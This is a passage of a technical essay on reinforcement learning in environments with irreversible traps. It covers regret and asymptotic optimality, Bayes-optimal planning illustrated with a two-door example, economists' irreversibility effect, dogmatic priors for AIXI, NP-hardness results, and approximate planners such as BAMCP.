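| Measure | Ruined at step 1 | Always earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1 | 9,000 |
| Regret against the best policy from the start | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Regret over 10-step episodes, taking the past as given | 9 | 1,000 |
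| Deviation regret at γ = 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10 |

Bowling and Elelimy concede that deviation regret cannot rank agents, because different agents produce different histories. They recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well to the situations it is in. Its results here are sensible for that purpose, since the second agent could improve at any time but never does, while nothing the first agent does can make a difference. However, deviation regret does not help decide whether an agent is safe.

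Estimating deviation regret can also be dangerous. Bowling and Elelimy note that an agent can estimate what a deviation would have earned if its own behaviour is random enough to include the deviation's actions. In the two-state example, an agent that learned about the ruinous action this way would have to take it with some minimum probability. Even if that probability were only 1 in 1,000 per step, the agent would take the ruinous action after about 1,000 steps on average.

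### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality is dangerous to require of an agent in every environment that a computer program could describe. The requirement looks undemanding in the two-state example because there are only two environments. They assume that the agent's future value in the true environment does not approach its maximum of 1, a condition they call "No Heaven".

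Suppose an agent has a red button that destroys it with probability 0.01 and otherwise does nothing. The agent presses the button ten times, survives, and never presses it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one up to this point but pays the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. In that environment, the agent could get a future value of 1 at any time by pressing the button again, but it gets less at every step because it never does, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. The same argument applies after any number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep pressing the button for as long as it exists. Its chance of survival is about 0.7% after 500 presses and approaches zero as the presses continue.

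Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for events in general. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event, with at least some fixed positive probability, by following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the No Heaven assumption holds, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only opportunities that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

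When applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, though they grant that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability. But a person or an autopilot that had lost every way of coming to harm would have lost most other abilities too. They mention that mental hospitals regard even pens as dangerous.

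Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial than the familiar failure of regret guarantees, because asymptotic optimality doesn't count past mistakes against the agent, yet an agent that achieves it is still doomed. Leike reaches a similar conclusion, crediting Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either falls into a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. One member of Cohen's group recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never learned whether he was missing a great opportunity. Cohen and colleagues conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different goal, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

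The theorem does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, and an agent that explores less and less often might last a very long time. It also depends on the class of environments being enormous. If the designers rule out sudden heavens in advance, the agent can be asymptotically optimal without pressing the button. The result is therefore a stronger objection to asymptotic optimality as a standard than to exploration itself, because the standard requires the agent to do well even in an improbable environment where the reward comes after the eleventh press.

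An agent that weighs probabilities can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and with probability 1/2 that step never comes. At γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start and giving it up if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another attempt is no longer worthwhile. If the action starts to give rewards at step 1,000, the agent will never find out and will receive half the possible reward from then on, but it will not take endless risks to avoid this loss.

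### Slow learning without traps

An environment can be free of traps and still be impossible to learn in a reasonable time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates this with a password game in which the agent enters a string of n binary digits into a terminal. If the string is the password, the agent reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, where it can stay indefinitely. If not, it has to start again, having learned only that this string was wrong. All other states give no reward.

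No mistake in this game is permanent, and the way back is short. An agent that has started on a wrong string can finish it and then enter the right one, which takes at most about 2n steps. The environment also has a short description, since a program for it needs only the rules and the n digits of the password. Finding the password is another matter, because each attempt rules out a single string:

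| Digits n | Possible passwords | Diameter, roughly | Average number of steps to find the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 20 | about a million | 40 | 10 million |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 80 | 2.2 × 10¹³ |

At one digit per second, guessing a password of 40 binary digits takes about 700,000 years on average. It takes this long because the agent gets no feedback on individual digits. If the terminal rejected each wrong digit immediately, as the lock with 20 positions rejects a wrong action, the agent would fail at most 40 times.

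Kosoy uses the password game to rule out regret bounds that are a product of powers of the environment's description length, its diameter and T, with the power of T smaller than 1. The description length measures how much there is to learn about the environment, and the diameter limits how much reward a mistake can lose. For slot machines, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a bound that depends in a similar way on the amount of information to be learned. In the password game, the description length and the diameter are both proportional to n, but an agent that doesn't know the password typically earns nothing for a time that grows exponentially with n. For large n, its regret exceeds any bound of this kind. The UCRL2 bound still holds, but only because it also grows with the number of states, which is about 2ⁿ here.

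Slow learning and permanent loss may hardly differ for an agent with a limited horizon. If the agent must guess a password of 40 binary digits within a million steps, it has time for 25,000 attempts, and its chance of success is about one in 44 million. It will almost certainly earn as little as an agent in state 2, although it has never made an irreversible move.

Kosoy attributes the failures in both the trap and password examples to the usual way of defining guarantees, not to the agent. However well an agent reasons, it cannot guess a random password or tell two unmarked actions apart, yet its regret is measured against a policy chosen with knowledge of the answer.

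## Bayes-optimal planning before an irreversible choice

Bayes-optimality depends on an agent's expected value under its own prior, not on a comparison with the best policy for the true environment. If an agent in Kosoy's two-state example thinks the two actions are equally likely to be the ruinous one, both have an expected value of 1−γ/2, so either is Bayes-optimal. An agent that then ends up in state 2 was unlucky but made no mistake by this standard. An agent that can gather evidence before it commits itself has to do more to be Bayes-optimal.

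### Beliefs as part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP is an MDP whose state includes the agent's beliefs. A belief b assigns a probability b(e) to each possible environment e, and the full state is the pair (s, b). If the agent takes action a in state s, it expects to reach s′ with probability

p(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(e) Pₑ(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all environments e. On reaching s′, it changes its belief in each environment to

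b′(e) = b(e) Pₑ(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, b, a)

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates Bayesian updating with a card game. A deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, labelled card 1 and card 2 in either order, and the player wins by guessing which card has two copies. Before guessing, she may draw a card as often as she likes, and each draw shows the doubled card with probability 2/3. If she initially assigns probability 3/4 to card 2 being the doubled one, drawing card 2 raises this to 6/7, and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5.

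Before she draws, the player can work out both possible beliefs and the probability that card 2 will come up, which is 7/12. The average of the two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 7/12 × 6/7 + 5/12 × 3/5, which is 3/4 again. She therefore cannot expect the draw to shift her belief in a particular direction, although on average it will leave her less uncertain.

The agent knows every transition probability of this enlarged MDP, because they all follow from its prior. Learning has become a planning problem with its own Bellman equation:

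V(s, b) = max over a of [ (1−γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

An observation has value only if it may change what the agent does later. V(s′, b′) includes this value, and the equation has no separate bonus for exploring. The same term accounts for irreversible losses, because a ruined state has zero value whatever the agent believes there. The agent can therefore weigh information directly against the risk of ruin.

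### Two doors and an unreliable look

Suppose an agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent considers each door equally likely to be the good one. At each step, it can either enter a door or look. A look gives no reward and indicates the good door with probability 0.8. Successive looks are independent.

Each look multiplies the odds in favour of the door it points to by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After six looks that point left and three that point right, the odds are 4^(6−3) = 64 to 1 in favour of the left door. The order of the looks doesn't matter, so the roughly one million possible sequences of 20 looks produce only 21 different beliefs.

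The best policy is to keep looking until one door leads by some number k, then enter it. That door is the good one with probability 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ+1). To find the value of this policy, let f(n) be its value when the good door leads by n, with negative n meaning that the bad door leads. Then f(k) = 1 and f(−k) = 0, and in between

f(n) = γ[ 0.8 f(n+1) + 0.2 f(n−1) ]

The solutions are combinations of xⁿ and yⁿ, where x and y are the roots of 0.8γz² − z + 0.2γ = 0. Fitting them to the two end points gives f(0) = 1/(xᵏ + yᵏ), which comes out as follows:

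| Required lead k | Chance of the good door | Average number of looks | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.0 | **0.720** | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.9 | 0.700 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.8 | 0.611 | **0.938** | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 6.6 | 0.522 | 0.933 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 8.3 | 0.444 | 0.920 | **0.991** |
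| 6 | 0.9998 | 10.0 | 0.377 | 0.905 | 0.990 |

The best lead is 1, 3 and 5 for horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, respectively. A patient agent gathers more evidence because it loses more reward by choosing the wrong door and relatively less by looking again.

Under the Bellman equation, the agent enters when entering is worth more than the discounted value of looking again. With a lead of one, entering is worth 0.8. Another look agrees with the first with probability 0.68 and otherwise returns the lead to zero. At γ = 0.9, looking again is worth 0.9 × (0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.720) = 0.783, so the agent enters. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.948, so the agent looks again. It then enters at a lead of three, where entering is worth 0.985 and another look is worth 0.980.

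Thompson sampling does badly here because it draws one environment and acts optimally for it, which means walking straight through that environment's good door. The agent enters a random door without looking and gets 0.5 at every horizon. An optimistic agent does the same. Looking is never the best action for an agent that knows its environment, so a method that always plans for a single environment will never look.

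### Priors with traps that an agent can learn

This prior is learnable even though entering the bad door is a trap. The Bayesian regret with the best lead is 0.280, 0.062 and 0.009 at the three discount factors in the table. The regret keeps falling because the agent requires a larger lead at longer horizons. If it always stopped at a lead of three, its regret could never fall below 1/65.

The regret with a required lead of k is at most

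1/(4ᵏ+1) + (1−γ)·k/0.6

The first term is the risk of entering the wrong door, and the second is the loss from looking. Increasing the required lead by one cuts the risk to about a quarter but adds fewer than two looks on average. At γ = 0.999999, a lead of 10 keeps the regret below 0.00002. Similarly, Bordais and Raskin point out that no strategy wins the card game with certainty, since any finite series of draws can be misleading, but the player can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes by drawing more cards.

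The example differs from the two unmarked actions of the previous section only in that the agent can look first. For the regret to approach zero, the looks also have to be safe. If each look had a 1% chance of destroying the agent, this risk would affect the value in the same way as a discount factor of 0.99. Even as γ approached 1, the best attainable value would approach only 0.938, the value in the column for γ = 0.99. The regret would then approach 0.062 instead of zero, and the prior would be unlearnable.

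*Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* states that if some algorithm can learn a countable class of environments, then Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, for any "non-dogmatic" prior, one that gives every environment in the class a positive probability. For a finite class, this is because the algorithm's average regret goes to zero and the Bayes-optimal policy's average regret cannot be larger, so its regret in each environment also goes to zero.

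### The irreversibility effect

Economists studied the same problem in the 1970s, with a landowner or a government in place of the learning agent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to postpone an irreversible step, a result called the irreversibility effect.

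For example, a forest owner is planning for two periods. Cleared land pays 3 in each period. If she keeps the forest, its fruit earns 2 in the first period. In the second, it earns 8 if a planned juice factory opens (probability 0.3) and nothing otherwise. She can still clear the forest at the start of the second period, when she will know whether the factory is opening.

If she ignores the fact that she will learn this, she compares fixed plans. Clearing now brings 3 + 3 = 6. Keeping the forest throughout brings 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4, and keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 2 + 3 = 5. Clearing now looks best. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if the factory opens and clear it otherwise, which is worth 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 6.5. The comparison depends on both learning and irreversibility:

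| Situation | Clear now | Keep for now |
|---|---|---|
| She learns nothing before the second period | 6 | 5 |
| She learns about the factory, and clearing is permanent | 6 | 6.5 |
| She learns about the factory, and can restore the forest for free | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5 here. The owner only wants the highest expected income, so this value does not come from risk aversion. If she could restore the forest for free, she would clear it now and decide later.

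The effect does not hold for every irreversible step. Information helps only where a choice remains. Once the owner in the example has cleared the land, she has nothing left to decide, so news about the factory is no use to her. The prospect of news can therefore only favour waiting. The agent at the two doors is in the same position, because it has no choices left once it enters a door.

Suppose instead that the standing forest pays 4 in each period. Cleared land pays 3 in the first period, and in the second the owner can plant it with either wheat or vines. One crop will sell for 6 and the other for nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that sells. Land cleared in the second period can't be planted in time. If she has to choose the crop without knowing which will sell, clearing now brings an expected 3 + 3 = 6, so she keeps the forest, which pays 8 over the two periods. If she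 will learn which crop sells before she plants, clearing now brings 3 + 6 = 9. In this case, the prospect of learning leads her to clear the forest, even though she can never get it back.

Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general test for first steps that can vary in size, such as clearing x hectares. Let J(x, b) be the owner's best expected value from the second period on, when she has cleared x hectares and holds belief b. The prospect of better information leads her to clear less if the derivative of J with respect to x is a concave function of b, and more if it is convex. If it is neither, the effect can go either way, and irreversibility alone does not guarantee concavity. In the standard example of saving, someone who expects to learn the return on her savings may spend more or less today, depending on the curvature of her utility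 function.

The economic model also assumes that information arrives whatever the owner does, which is not true for the agent in Kosoy's two-state example.

### Optimal under which prior?

Bayes-optimality guarantees good average performance over the environments in the prior, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that an agent lives in only one universe, and it is unclear why a high average over imagined universes should mean success in the real one.

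A small error in the prior does little harm. Bordais and Raskin prove that moving 0.01 of probability from one environment to another changes the best attainable chance of success by at most 0.01. If an agent plans with one of these two priors when the other is correct, its chance of success under the correct prior is therefore at most 0.02 below the best attainable. The same reasoning applies to normalised rewards.

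Evidence may never correct large errors in the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealised Bayes-optimal agent with a universal prior, which gives every computable environment a positive probability. They show that such a prior can still make AIXI follow almost any policy, however silly, because it expects a bad outcome if it stops.

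Let π be the policy, ξ the agent's original mixture of all computable environments, and ε a small number. They construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1+ε) of the total. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. The expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in the other 1% of cases. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because it makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology, here π, until it expects almost no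 reward from conforming.

In the two-door example, the agent does well by refusing to risk a permanent loss until it has good evidence. The agent with the dogmatic prior also avoids a permanent loss that it considers likely, but it can't get evidence without deviating from its policy. The Bellman equation treats both cases the same way. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a partial cure for bad priors. Exploration would let the agent correct its prior if the prior is wrong, but if the prior is right, a single test would cause the permanent loss.

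The strength of the effect depends on how much weight the prior gives to hell. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.4 per step from its habit and 0.7 from an alternative, but believes that switching will send it to hell with probability w. It switches if 0.7(1−w) exceeds 0.4, which means w must be below about 0.43. If the prior gave hell a probability of one in a thousand, the agent would refuse to switch only when the improvement was very small. An unreasonable prior is a danger, but the theorem doesn't show that sensible priors tend to have this effect.

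Leike and Hutter also show that, for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI's expected value differ from that policy's by less than the margin in every environment. This strengthens Kosoy's complaint that the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence depends on a choice of programming language. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it plans with a different universal prior from the one used in the measure. Leike and Hutter construct another prior for an agent with a lifetime of m steps, in which an m-bit string scrambles the agent's actions and every such string is equally likely. No action then has a predictable effect, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. They consider this prior unnatural because its programming language has no program of m bits or fewer.

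Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it is non-dogmatic as the term is used in the proposition about learnable classes. Their result is compatible with that proposition because the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

### How hard the computation is

Planning for the two doors is easy because a single number summarizes all the evidence, but in general the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

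Without traps, planning under uncertainty is feasible in a weak sense. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* notes that Thompson sampling then approaches Bayes-optimality in polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of MDPs, but that it no longer does when there are traps. Kosoy first asked whether any fast algorithm could approach Bayes-optimality with traps, then added that the problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic. Approximating the best value to within some constant divided by the number of hypotheses is also NP-hard. She has also stated that checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. Her posts don't prove these results, but for the first she cites an answer on a theoretical computer science question-and-answer site.

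Both claims follow from a construction based on satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. The construction has one hypothesis per clause, all equally likely. The agent walks down a corridor with one switch per variable and sets each switch to true or false as it passes. If the hypothesis for a clause is correct, the first switch setting that makes that clause true takes the agent to a state with a reward of 1 forever. If the agent reaches the end of the corridor without making the clause true, it gets 0 forever.

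Every hypothesis is deterministic, and n variables require only n + 2 states. While the agent is in the corridor, it has learned only that its settings so far have failed, so its policy amounts to one fixed list of settings. As γ approaches 1, the policy's value approaches the share of clauses that the list makes true. With N clauses, the largest possible share is 1 if all of them can be true together and at most 1 − 1/N otherwise. A planner that could calculate the best value with an error below 1/(2N) would therefore solve satisfiability. This error bound agrees with the accuracy Kosoy gives.

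One example has two variables and the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". Every setting makes exactly three of them true, so the best value is 3/4. An agent that knew the relevant clause could always reach the reward, so the Bayesian regret approaches 1/4 and the prior is not learnable. If we remove one clause, the other three can all be true together, and the prior becomes learnable. In general, a prior of this kind is learnable exactly when all its clauses can be satisfied together, so checking learnability is NP-hard.

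If the end of the corridor led back to the start, the agent could set every switch to true on its first walk and to false on its second. It would reach the reward under every hypothesis, without any difficult computation. The problem is hard because the corridor ends in a trap. Johan Håstad's results on approximating satisfiability imply that even a rough solution can be hard to compute. When every clause has three different variables, random settings make 7/8 of the clauses true on average. Even when some choice of settings makes every clause true, it is NP-hard to find settings that make noticeably more than 7/8 of them true.

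*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the problem as NP-hard even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. "Small" here can only mean a number that grows moderately with the size of the problem, not a fixed number such as five. Each observation either rules out a deterministic hypothesis or leaves its weight relative to the other remaining hypotheses unchanged, so the agent's belief depends only on which hypotheses remain. With 10 hypotheses and 50 states, there are at most 1,023 × 50 = 51,150 combinations of belief and state, which a computer can handle easily. With 100 hypotheses, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of remaining hypotheses.

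### Related hardness results

Other researchers have proved results about similar problems, but with important differences. In 2012, Iadine Chadès and colleagues introduced hidden-model MDPs for managing threatened species, where ecologists know a population's current state but have several rival models of the population. A hidden-model MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP with a finite list of models. They proved that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes everything in NP.

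Raskin and Sankur's *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) also starts from a list of possible environments but uses no prior. The goal is to find one strategy that reaches a required probability of success in every environment. Such a strategy may need to randomise. If the agent has to choose between the two doors without looking, tossing a coin gives it a 1/2 chance of success in both environments, whereas always taking the left door fails in one of them. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best guarantee of this kind always equals the best average probability of success under the least favourable prior. For the doors, that prior gives each door a probability of 1/2.

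When the required success probability is 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, a prior that covers every environment gives the same answer as the worst case. Building on earlier work, Bordais and Raskin report that deciding whether an agent can achieve such success is PSPACE-complete in general, but takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. The goals they study concern which states the agent visits in the long run, without discounting, so the result does not carry over directly to every problem with rewards. For goals such as reaching the good door, success arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment is almost the same as learnability.

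The problem is still PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, when the environments all work the same way. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows this for sets of MDPs with identical transitions, in which only the labels that the agent sees on the states may differ. The paper also identifies problems that are in the easier classes P or NP when there is a single known environment, but are PSPACE-complete when there are several candidates.

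In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) study robust regret, the largest regret a policy could have in any environment from a continuous range. They consider policies that depend only on the current state, so a single such policy cannot learn. Finding the one with the lowest robust regret is NP-hard and also coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. Even checking that a given policy's robust regret stays below some limit is coNP-hard.

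| Problem | Possible environments | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic hypotheses with traps | A list with a prior | Highest average reward, γ near 1 | NP-hard |
| Hidden-model MDP | A list with a prior | Highest average reward in a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Multiple-environment MDP | A list, with or without a prior | Success probability arbitrarily close to 1 | PSPACE-complete; polynomial for a fixed number of environments |
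| Robust regret | A continuous range, no prior | Smallest worst-case regret without learning | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

Engelen and colleagues also propose preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them during use. They measure such a portfolio by the regret of its best member in each environment. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount. A single calibration has a worst-case regret of 1/4, a portfolio of three has 1/16, and a portfolio of five has 1/64. They acknowledge that the measure leaves out the loss incurred in finding the best member. This loss may be small for the actuator, because a failed attempt can be followed by another. In the two-door case, the portfolio "enter left, enter right" has zero regret by this measure, but an agent that tries a member to see how well it works has already made its irreversible choice.

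Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, and many problems are easier. Brunskill reports in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed efficiently in many domains with finitely many possible worlds. In her experiments, this policy performed substantially better than a leading algorithm with a different kind of learning guarantee. The number of distinct beliefs the planner has to consider makes a large difference. In the door problem, 20 looks can lead to only 21 beliefs, while the settings of 20 switches in the corridor can lead to as many as a million.

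## Approximations to Bayes-optimal planning

A planner that cannot work through every belief it might come to hold has to simplify the problem, and the simplification may remove what would have kept it out of a trap. The two-door problem, with looks that are right 80% of the time, is a good test because we can compare each method with the exact solution, which requires a lead of 1, 3 or 5 at horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps respectively.

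### Planning with a single model

The methods that need the least computation replace the agent's belief with one model and plan as if that model were certainly correct. One of them is Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. It makes the agent enter a random door without looking, so the agent gets 0.5 at every horizon. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes a version that draws a new model at every step. Redrawing doesn't help here, because the agent has already walked through a door by the time it draws again.

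An agent can also plan with the average of its models. In the averaged model, each door leads to the reward with probability 1/2 no matter how often the agent looks, so the agent enters at once and again gets 0.5. Some methods add a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. This bonus applies to the untried doors as well as to looking, so whether the agent looks first depends on the details of the bonus and not on the danger. Guez and colleagues report that the early behaviour of such methods is very sensitive to the exact bonus, which is a problem in environments with traps, where the early steps may determine the outcome.

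### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

An agent can instead estimate the value of one more observation by comparing the best it could do now with the best it could do just after observing. At the start, entering is worth 0.5 and looking once before entering is worth 0.8γ, so the agent looks first.

If the first look points left, the left door is worth 0.8. A second look points left with probability 0.68, which raises the left door's value to 0.941, and right with probability 0.32, which makes both doors worth 0.5. The expected value of the better door after the second look is 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as before. By this calculation the second look has no value, because it can at most make the doors equal and so never gives the agent a reason to switch to the right-hand door. The agent therefore enters with a lead of one at every horizon, and its Bayesian regret never falls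 below 0.2, even though the prior is learnable.

An agent that looks two steps ahead makes the same mistake one look later. An agent that considers at most d further looks never waits for a lead greater than d, so its regret is at least 1/(4ᵈ+1). This bound is less than 0.001 at d = 5. In this example, the necessary depth grows with the horizon, but slowly.

### Searching a tree of beliefs

Guez and colleagues search deeper without examining every branch. Before each real action, their algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), simulates many possible futures:

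1. It draws one model from the agent's current belief and uses it for the whole simulation.
2. At each history already in the tree, it chooses the action with the highest Q + c√(ln N / Nₐ). Q is the action's average result so far, N counts the simulations that reached this history, Nₐ counts those that then took the action, and c is a constant.
3. When it reaches a new history, it adds it to the tree and continues with a simple default policy until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
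4. It uses the total reward to update the average of every action along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

The draw in step 1 is the same as in posterior sampling, but the agent averages over many draws before it acts. Suppose 1,000 simulations begin with a look. The left door is good in about 500 of them, and the look points left in about 400 of those and about 100 of the others. The 500 simulations in which the look points left share one branch of the tree, and entering the left door from that branch succeeds in 400 of them. The average is 0.8, which is the correct posterior probability that the left door is good, although the program never applied Bayes' rule inside the tree.

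Step 2 is optimistic about actions with few trials. This optimism ruins an agent that acts on it in the real environment, but a simulated agent can go through the bad door hundreds of times without loss.

Guez and colleagues prove that the estimated value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows. The theorem holds with or without traps, because the search only has to solve a Bayes-adaptive MDP with known probabilities. It doesn't specify how many simulations are enough, and because planning with traps is NP-hard, it is very unlikely that any moderate number is always enough.

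With few simulations, the default policy matters. If it picks at random between looking and the two doors, a look followed by random behaviour is worth about 0.49 at γ = 0.99, slightly less than entering at once. The search favours looking only when the tree also contains the choices that follow it. The search can also miss rare dangers. If a hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 simulations will never sample it, and a slightly better average under the other hypotheses could lead the agent into a trap that never appeared in the simulations.

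BAMCP did well on standard benchmarks. In a maze, it collected an average total reward of 965, compared with 671 for the best rival under the same time limit. An older method based on the value of information had scored 818, but its computing time was not recorded. BAMCP also worked on an infinite grid, partly because it samples only the parts of a model that a simulation uses. These experiments measure efficient exploration and provide little evidence about permanent mistakes.

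### Merging similar beliefs

Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, ask how long a planner has to keep track of beliefs. They define the information horizon of a policy as the first step by which the agent is certain of its environment, whatever has happened. The information horizon of the whole problem is the largest value over all policies, and it is infinite if any policy might never resolve the agent's uncertainty. If it is finite, the planner can solve each candidate MDP separately and plan over combinations of state and belief only up to that step. With 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 10, this reduces the computation spent on those combinations about a hundredfold.

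The information horizon measures how hard planning is, not how much value the agent can expect to lose. In Kosoy's example with two unmarked actions, any first move reveals the environment, so the information horizon is 2, the smallest possible for an uncertain agent. Planning is trivial, yet the agent loses half the value on average. In the two-door example, the information horizon is infinite because an agent that only looks never becomes completely certain, but a good policy loses very little.

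To make planning feasible in such cases, Arumugam and Singh merge nearby beliefs. They choose a finite set of reference beliefs, including certainty in each model, so that every belief lies within a distance δ of one of them. In the door example with δ = 0.25, three reference beliefs are enough, namely certainty in either door and an even split. After one look, the agent has a belief of 0.8, which is closer to certainty than to the even split. An agent that rounds its belief to the nearest reference therefore enters after one look and is wrong one time in five. Arumugam and Singh warn that coarse merging can cause this kind of premature, mistaken certainty.

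Their bound on the loss applies to an agent that keeps its exact belief and uses the rounded problem only to value what comes after its next action. This agent does much better in the door problem. With a lead of one, it correctly values entering at 0.8, but it expects one more look to make it almost certain which door is right, so at γ = 0.99 it values looking at about 0.99. It keeps looking until the lead is four. The rounding makes it overestimate the value of looking rather than the value of entering, and this reduces its return only slightly.

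| Method | Lead at which the agent enters | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One look ahead | 1 | 0.720 | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| Two looks ahead | 1, 2, 2 | 0.720 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| Rounded belief | 1 | 0.720 | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| Exact belief, rounded future | 2, 4, 5 | 0.700 | 0.933 | 0.991 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1, 3, 5 | 0.720 | 0.938 | 0.991 |

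The bound is far more pessimistic than the results in the table. At step h of H, it limits the loss in total reward to 4δ(H−h)(H−h+1)². In a 100-step task, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 out of 100 requires a δ of about 0.0000025. With just two models, that means about 200,000 reference beliefs, whereas the exact problem has only 201, one for each possible lead.

### Metacognitive agents

In all these methods, the designer decides in advance how to simplify. Kosoy proposes an agent that learns a suitable simplification itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this a metacognitive agent, and she has since sketched how such an agent would deal with traps.

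Her sketch relies on priors for which prediction is easy even though planning is hard. In the corridor of switches, a program can quickly compute the chance that the next setting will bring the reward, given the settings so far, but it can't quickly find the best list of settings.

A metacognitive agent has, besides its ordinary actions and observations, an internal interface through which it can run programs and see their output. One program it can run is its prior, which takes a real or imagined history and returns the probability of each possible next observation.

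The agent then forms metahypotheses, which are hypotheses about what such programs output. A useful metahypothesis describes the prior coarsely enough to make planning easy. For the doors, it could be a machine with eleven states that tracks the lead from −5 to 5 and specifies that entering at a lead of five succeeds with probability at least 0.999. A planner can solve this machine at once, whereas 100 looks can produce about 10³⁰ sequences of results.

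An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express "at least" because it can give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and the agent plans for the worst case within the range. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the framework is for learners with no hypothesis that describes the real world exactly. A learner that uses only coarse descriptions is in that position. A machine that records only which door is ahead would put the chance of success between 0.8 and 1, and a planner would assume 0.8, whereas rounding with δ = 0.25 turned the same 0.8 into certainty. As long as the ranges are correct, coarseness makes this agent too cautious but doesn't make it overconfident.

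Two algorithms do the work:

- A metalearning algorithm searches for a metahypothesis that fits the prior. It can query any history, including those in which the agent is ruined, so it does not have to balance exploration against reward.
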